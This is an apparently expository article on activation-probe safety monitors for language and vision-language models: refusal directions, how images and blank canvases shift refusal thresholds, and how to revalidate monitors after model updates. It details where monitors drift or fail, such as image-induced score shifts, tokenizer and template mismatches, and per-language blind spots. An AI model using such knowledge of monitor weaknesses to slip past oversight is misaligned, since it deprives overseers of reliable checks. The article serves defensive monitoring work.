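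Tarng and colleagues found a shared effect without any special training. They used ordinary sentences about smiling to pick out a feature, then subtracted it while Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model drew a face in SVG. The smile became straight at intermediate strength and then a frown. Subtracting the same feature also produced a frown in ASCII art. The model was writing coordinates in the SVG, so the feature's influence isn't limited to choosing the word "smile". Features that make a concept's name more likely as the next word steered drawings better than features that only respond to the concept, so how strongly a feature fires on a drawing is a poor guide to how well it will change the drawing.

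### A text-trained refusal direction on images

Safety training mostly uses text, so developers would like a safety direction found on text to work on images as well. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested the difference between a model's mean activations on text prompts it refuses and on text prompts it answers, taken at the last position before the reply. This is a direction for refusal, and earlier research on text models found a separate signal for harmfulness.

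When the researchers plotted Gemma 3's activations for 100 safe and unsafe images, both kinds scored high along d. They attributed this to a component that all images share, which they estimated by averaging the activations for plain images in random colours. They then subtracted this average, μ, from every image activation.

To see what the correction does, they asked each model to caption safe and unsafe images, and steered it towards refusal only when an image's score was positive. Each cell gives the percentage of safe images refused, then the percentage of unsafe images refused.

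| Model | No steering | Steering, uncorrected | Steering, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |

On its own, Molmo2 refuses almost no unsafe images, but the text-trained direction distinguishes most of them from safe ones once the researchers remove the offset. The method also raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for unsafe videos from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

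D'Incà and colleagues conclude that the correction recovers safety information that the visual component had obscured. For a linear monitor, the correction can be described more simply as moving the threshold. Subtracting μ lowers every image's score by the same amount, d·μ, so the ranking of images doesn't change, as with the shift between two scripts. The paper's evidence for better separation uses cosine similarity, which also depends on the length of the activation. For example, if d = (1, 0) and μ = (3, 10), an unsafe image at (4, 10) and a safe one at (2, 10) score 4 and 2 before the correction and 1 and −1 after it. The gap between the scores stays at 2, but the gap between their cosine similarities with d grows from 0.18 to 2.

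A developer can therefore get the same benefit by raising a monitor's threshold by d·μ for prompts with images.

Scores also vary with the kind of task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) placed prompts on a refusal scale where the average harmless text prompt is 0 and the average harmful one is 1. In Qwen3-VL, requests to locate something in an image averaged only 0.23 when harmful and 0.15 when benign. In a second model, the averages were 0.08 and 0.04. Comparable harmful requests phrased as questions about the image scored higher. A threshold halfway along the text scale would miss the typical harmful request to locate something.

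### A blank image shifts the decision to refuse

Even a blank image can change whether a vision-language model refuses a request. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in total.

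Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The study computes

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both. The white canvas raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones. The value of c fell from −0.52 to −1.25, and d′ fell from about 1.5 to 1.2.

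The canvas clearly shifted c in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 more permissive. Ordinary photographs had nearly the same effect, with a correlation of up to 0.97 across settings. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the shift in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a comparison.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that refusal depends mainly on harmful text. In nine of ten models, harmful images with benign questions led to refusals less than 26% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reject the view that refusal depends mainly on the text, but the measurements are compatible. The wording of a request can matter more than an image's content, while the presence of any image still shifts the threshold for refusal.

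Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an internal refusal signal changes along with refusal behaviour. They fitted the relation between the signal and refusals on text-only requests, then used it to predict how the canvas would change refusals of harmless requests.

| Model | Actual change, percentage points | Change predicted from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Clean" version | −16.6 | −13.3 |
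| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, "Mixed" version | +15.2 | −0.2 |

A monitor that reads this signal would raise more or fewer alarms in the first three models just because a user attached a picture. In the last two, its alarm rate would stay steady while the model's behaviour changed. That is fine for detecting harmful requests, but not for predicting refusals.

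In Qwen3-VL-8B, the shift has a causal effect on refusals. For text-only prompts, adding the canvas's average effect on the last activation raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100, while adding a random direction of the same size lowered them to 39. For prompts with the canvas, subtracting the canvas's average effect lowered refusals from 81 to 64.

These results qualify the earlier advice to attach a probe to the marker that closes the user's turn. The marker comes after the image, so the image can shift the activation there. If the request comes before the image, the image doesn't change the activations at the request's words, so a probe there gives the same score with or without it. But that probe can't detect a harmful instruction inside the image. A monitor for both kinds of input therefore needs probes at both places, with a separate threshold at the marker for prompts that contain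 images.

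## Testing a monitor after the input pipeline changes

Some companies that sell access to large models now run probes on them. Google DeepMind's work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* led to probes for cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe at Anthropic that screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic also introduced probes for misuse alongside Claude Opus 4.6, according to Fortune (2026), and Cyber Security News counts six new ones for cybersecurity.

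These publications explain how to build a probe in much more detail than how to keep it working on the next model. Yet Opus 4.7, which has a new tokenizer, came out only two months after Opus 4.6.

Someone approving a monitor for a new version can, in order, record what changed, assemble a test set of raw inputs, choose how to rebuild the monitor, reset its threshold, test each kind of input separately, and run the old and new monitors side by side.

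### What a few extra false alarms cost

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful prompts (a recall of 0.90). After an update, recall stays the same but the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%.

| | 1% false alarms | 3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 999 | 2,997 |
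| Share of alarms that are real | 8.3% | 2.9% |

A reviewer who used to find one harmful prompt in every 12 alarms now finds one in 34.

Real model updates can degrade a monitor much more. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates, two of which it tested on a second set of prompts. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. None of the updates changed the vocabulary size, so this kind of failure can happen without a new tokenizer.

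Recall and false alarms have to be measured together. In the update with the largest rise in false alarms, recall also rose, from 0.40 to 0.79, so a test on harmful prompts alone would have shown only an improvement. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their old rate, but recall fell from 0.74 to 0.37.

The Gemini developers chose a threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on benign questions about security.

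### Record what changed

The record should cover the tokenizer, the chat template (including its default system message), the rules for resizing images and resampling audio, the layer and position the probe reads, and the serving software. The template is easy to overlook. Llama 3.1 adds a default system message that Llama 3 lacked, and Qwen2.5 changed the wording of Qwen2's, so the same user prompt gives the model a different input.

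Serving software can also give a probe the wrong vector. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, each layer of a Llama-type model returns two tensors whose sum is the activation. *Undercurrent* warns that code that takes only the first tensor gets the output of the layer's MLP instead. That vector has the right length, so the probe still returns a score. Comparing activations from the research code and the production server on a few prompts catches this error before anyone attributes it to the new model.

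If a setting can be changed back on its own, it's worth doing so to see whether it caused a problem. For example, if false alarms on screenshots rise with a new version but fall again when the same screenshots are first shrunk to the old size limit, the cause is probably the resolution rather than the new weights.

### Keep the test set as raw text, images and sound

Stored activations and token positions are valid only for the model that produced them, so the test set should consist of the original strings, image files and recordings, at their original resolution and sampling rate. Labels for part of an input should refer to characters, pixels or seconds, since "tokens 40 to 52" will cover different content after the pipeline changes.

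Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, show that text recorded from one model can help build a probe for another. They built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam using more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. Some of the conversations came from other models, so the researchers ran the recorded text through Beam to get its activations. The same text could also be run through Beam's successor.

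This works for labels that describe the text, such as whether a request is harmful, but the developer has to collect new labels for the model's own behaviour, such as refusals or sycophancy.

The benign half of the set needs both ordinary traffic and harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The Gemini developers also took their validation and test prompts from different sources, so they didn't choose the threshold on the same kind of data they tested it on.

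### Retrain, transfer or classify the raw input

Retraining remains the first choice when labelled examples are available. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, probes retrained after fine-tuning recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Anthropic's published work also uses a separate probe for each model. Cunningham and colleagues ran their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production probe runs on Sonnet 4.5. They trained the experimental probe on scores from a text classifier and got about the same results as with the original labels. A developer with a good text classifier can therefore label new training data automatically, though the probe may reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

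A large training set can require substantial computation. The next model would have to process all 2.1 billion tokens in Alfano and colleagues' training conversations. For Gemini, training probes on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones, so the developers designed probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

Transfer is the fallback when those examples are unavailable, and it can also serve as a stopgap until a native probe is ready. It still requires a new threshold. The study of the 16 updates also mapped the new activations back into the old space and kept the old threshold. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 of them with a rotation. The 27 cases included some fine-tuned models.

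A separate classifier that reads the raw input doesn't depend on the guarded model's activations, so if the classifier stays the same, a new tokenizer in the guarded model doesn't change its scores on the same prompts. The drawback is the extra computation. Anthropic reports that its first generation of separate classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run its models, while the newer combination of a probe and a classifier adds about 1%.

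A monitor's accuracy depends on the task. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces of long conversations, and a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. The results were much closer on single requests, where the probe caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7% of benign requests, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. The probe had specialised training and Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow, so a classifier trained for the task might do better than Kimi K3.

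There is a good case for using both a probe and a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that their errors are more independent than those of two text classifiers, and that combining them worked better than using either alone. During an upgrade, the classifier also provides a check that didn't change along with the model. For images, it can serve as that check only if it receives them at a resolution at least as high as the guarded model does. Otherwise it may be unable to read small print that the new model can read.

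### Monitors built on SAE features

An SAE adds another dataset whose format has to match. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on the SAE features of Anthropic models to detect prompts about biological weapons. Some models learn from text with "Human" and "Assistant" tags that mark who is speaking. The researchers found that the data for the SAE and the classifier should include these tags if the model's training data did, and omit them if it didn't. Adding the missing tags to the classifier's data improved its performance. They report that consistent tags also matter for probes on raw activations, but don't show that result.

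A new chat template can create the same mismatch. If the developer retrains only the classifier, it still relies on an SAE trained on text in the old format. Good results on old prompts don't rule out this mismatch, so the test prompts need to use the exact template that the production system uses.

SAE features may transfer better across other changes of format. In work they describe as preliminary, Bricken and colleagues tested classifiers on prompts translated into other languages or converted to base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). The classifier using SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using raw activations.

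Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* when they looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered. The best features from one dataset worked on some other datasets and failed on others, and linear probes were also inconsistent. For some of the difficult datasets, the SAE contained good features that the search on the original dataset had not selected. A developer should therefore repeat the feature search with examples in the new format before concluding that an SAE can't detect something. Automatic labels can't replace this search, because many that fit English text did not fit Serbian text.

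### Reset the threshold

To see how a change in scores affects the alarms, suppose benign prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3.61, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If the scores follow bell curves:

| Change in all scores | False alarms | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| Rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.96 |
| Shrink by a fifth | 0.2% | 0.76 |

AUROC is the same in all three rows. When scores bunch together, as in the last row, the monitor becomes quieter and misses more.

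The study of the 16 updates turns this into a check that needs only stored benign prompts. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of their scores on the old model, μ₁ and σ₁ the same on the new one, and T the threshold. The estimated change in the false-alarm rate is

G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Q(u) is the share of a standard bell curve above u. A G of at least 2 or at most 0.5 counts as a warning. In 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the check caught 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Counting alarms directly is simpler but noisier, because at a 1% rate only about ten of 1,000 benign prompts lie above the threshold.

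In the nine tests from the first part of the study, resetting the threshold on the same benign prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

A threshold's target false-positive rate holds only for prompts similar to those used to set it. Alfano and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of benign conversations. It flagged 5.4% of those in their main test set, 5.7% of benign security questions and 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions. They also set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies, which score differently even when benign.

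Recall needs to be measured again after the threshold is reset. In the study of fine-tuned and compressed models, the median AUROC of harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but their median recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.10. Changing the threshold can recover that recall only by allowing more false alarms. Ordinary AUROC can understate such losses, so *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, instead measures recall over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

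A two-stage system has more settings to reset. For suspicious exchanges, Anthropic's production system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. If a new model halved the probe's scores, the classifier's influence relative to the probe's would double, even if the 0.55 and 0.45 weights stayed the same.

### How many examples a test needs

Suppose the old monitor has a recall of 0.90 on 200 harmful prompts and the new one has 0.80 on another 200. The standard error of the difference is

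√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200) ≈ 0.035

so the drop of 0.10 is 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. A drop to 0.87 is only 0.9 standard errors and could easily be chance. Detecting it as clearly as the larger drop would take almost 1,800 harmful prompts per version.

Testing both versions on the same 200 prompts helps, because only prompts whose verdict changed affect the comparison. If the new monitor misses eight prompts that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed, the net loss is six prompts, or 0.03 of the total. The standard error is about √(8 + 2) ≈ 3.2 prompts, so the drop is 1.9 standard errors. This is inconclusive, but it's a good reason to test more prompts.

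### Test each kind of input separately

Overall recall can hide a serious failure on one group of prompts. Suppose 20 of the 200 harmful prompts are in Cyrillic, and after the change the monitor catches 6 of them instead of 18, while its results on the other prompts stay the same. Overall recall falls from 0.90 to 0.84, which is 1.8 standard errors if the two versions are treated as separate samples. Recall on the Cyrillic prompts falls from 0.90 to 0.30, which is 4.9 standard errors.

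In the Gemini study, a linear probe that averaged over all positions missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Its weighted error across all tests was only 6.2%, partly because the weighting gave heavy weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The probe the developers selected, which averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest result, missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the long ones.

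Even this design depends on the tokenizer. If the same text takes 1.35 times as many tokens, as it can with Opus 4.7, a ten-token window covers only as much text as about seven tokens did before. Developers should therefore reconsider the window length too when retraining.

The groups should match the recorded changes. If the tokenizer changed, the test needs separate results for each script, language and range of prompt lengths, and for computer code. If the image pipeline changed, it needs results for small and large images, including sizes just above and below the point where the grid changes. Each harm category also needs its own results, because the same updates affect some probes more than others. In the study of fine-tuned and compressed models, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests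 from safe ones with similar wording.

A good result on a small group of prompts is limited evidence. If none of 50 benign prompts in some language sets off the monitor, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate still extends to about 7%. For zero alarms in 3,217 coding sessions, Alfano and colleagues give an upper end of 0.12%. Bad results can also mislead. Among 20 groups, about one will differ by at least two standard errors by chance, so testers should retest a suspicious group on new examples before changing the monitor.

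### Run the old and new monitors side by side

A stored test set can't contain everything that users will send, so Cunningham and colleagues tested their system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting on December 1, 2025. They used a shadow deployment, in which the monitor's verdicts don't affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

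When upgrading a model, the developer can send a sample of real prompts to both the old and new models, each with its own monitor. If the monitor uses only the prompt, the old model doesn't have to generate a reply, which saves compute. Reviewers then read a random sample of the prompts on which the monitors disagree. Prompts that only the old monitor flagged may be new misses, and prompts that only the new one flagged may be new false alarms. A text classifier can help find harmful prompts that both monitors missed.

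The pattern of disagreement often suggests where to look.

| What the developer sees | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms rise for every kind of input | All scores have shifted upwards | Reset the threshold, then measure recall again |
| Scores bunch together and alarms become rare | Wrong tensor or layer, or a probe direction that no longer fits | Compare activations with the research code, then train a native probe |
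| One script goes quiet | The signal is weaker or lies in another direction in that script | Train with examples in that script |
| One image size goes quiet | A different grid, or detail lost in resizing | Run the same image at the old size |
| False alarms rise mainly for long prompts or large images | The monitor takes the highest score over more positions | Calibrate by length, or change the pooling rule |
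| More traffic goes to the second stage, but refusals stay the same | The probe's scores have risen and the classifier is correcting for them | Reset the probe's threshold to save computation |

The developer should write down the approval limits before seeing the results, and state them as recall and false-alarm rates for each group. A rule that rejected a probe only if its AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 would have approved the probe in all 18 tests in the study of the 16 updates, including the one in which recall fell by half.

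The new monitor can also be approved for some kinds of input before others. If it passes on text but fails on large screenshots, it can take over for text-only prompts while a separate classifier handles prompts with images.
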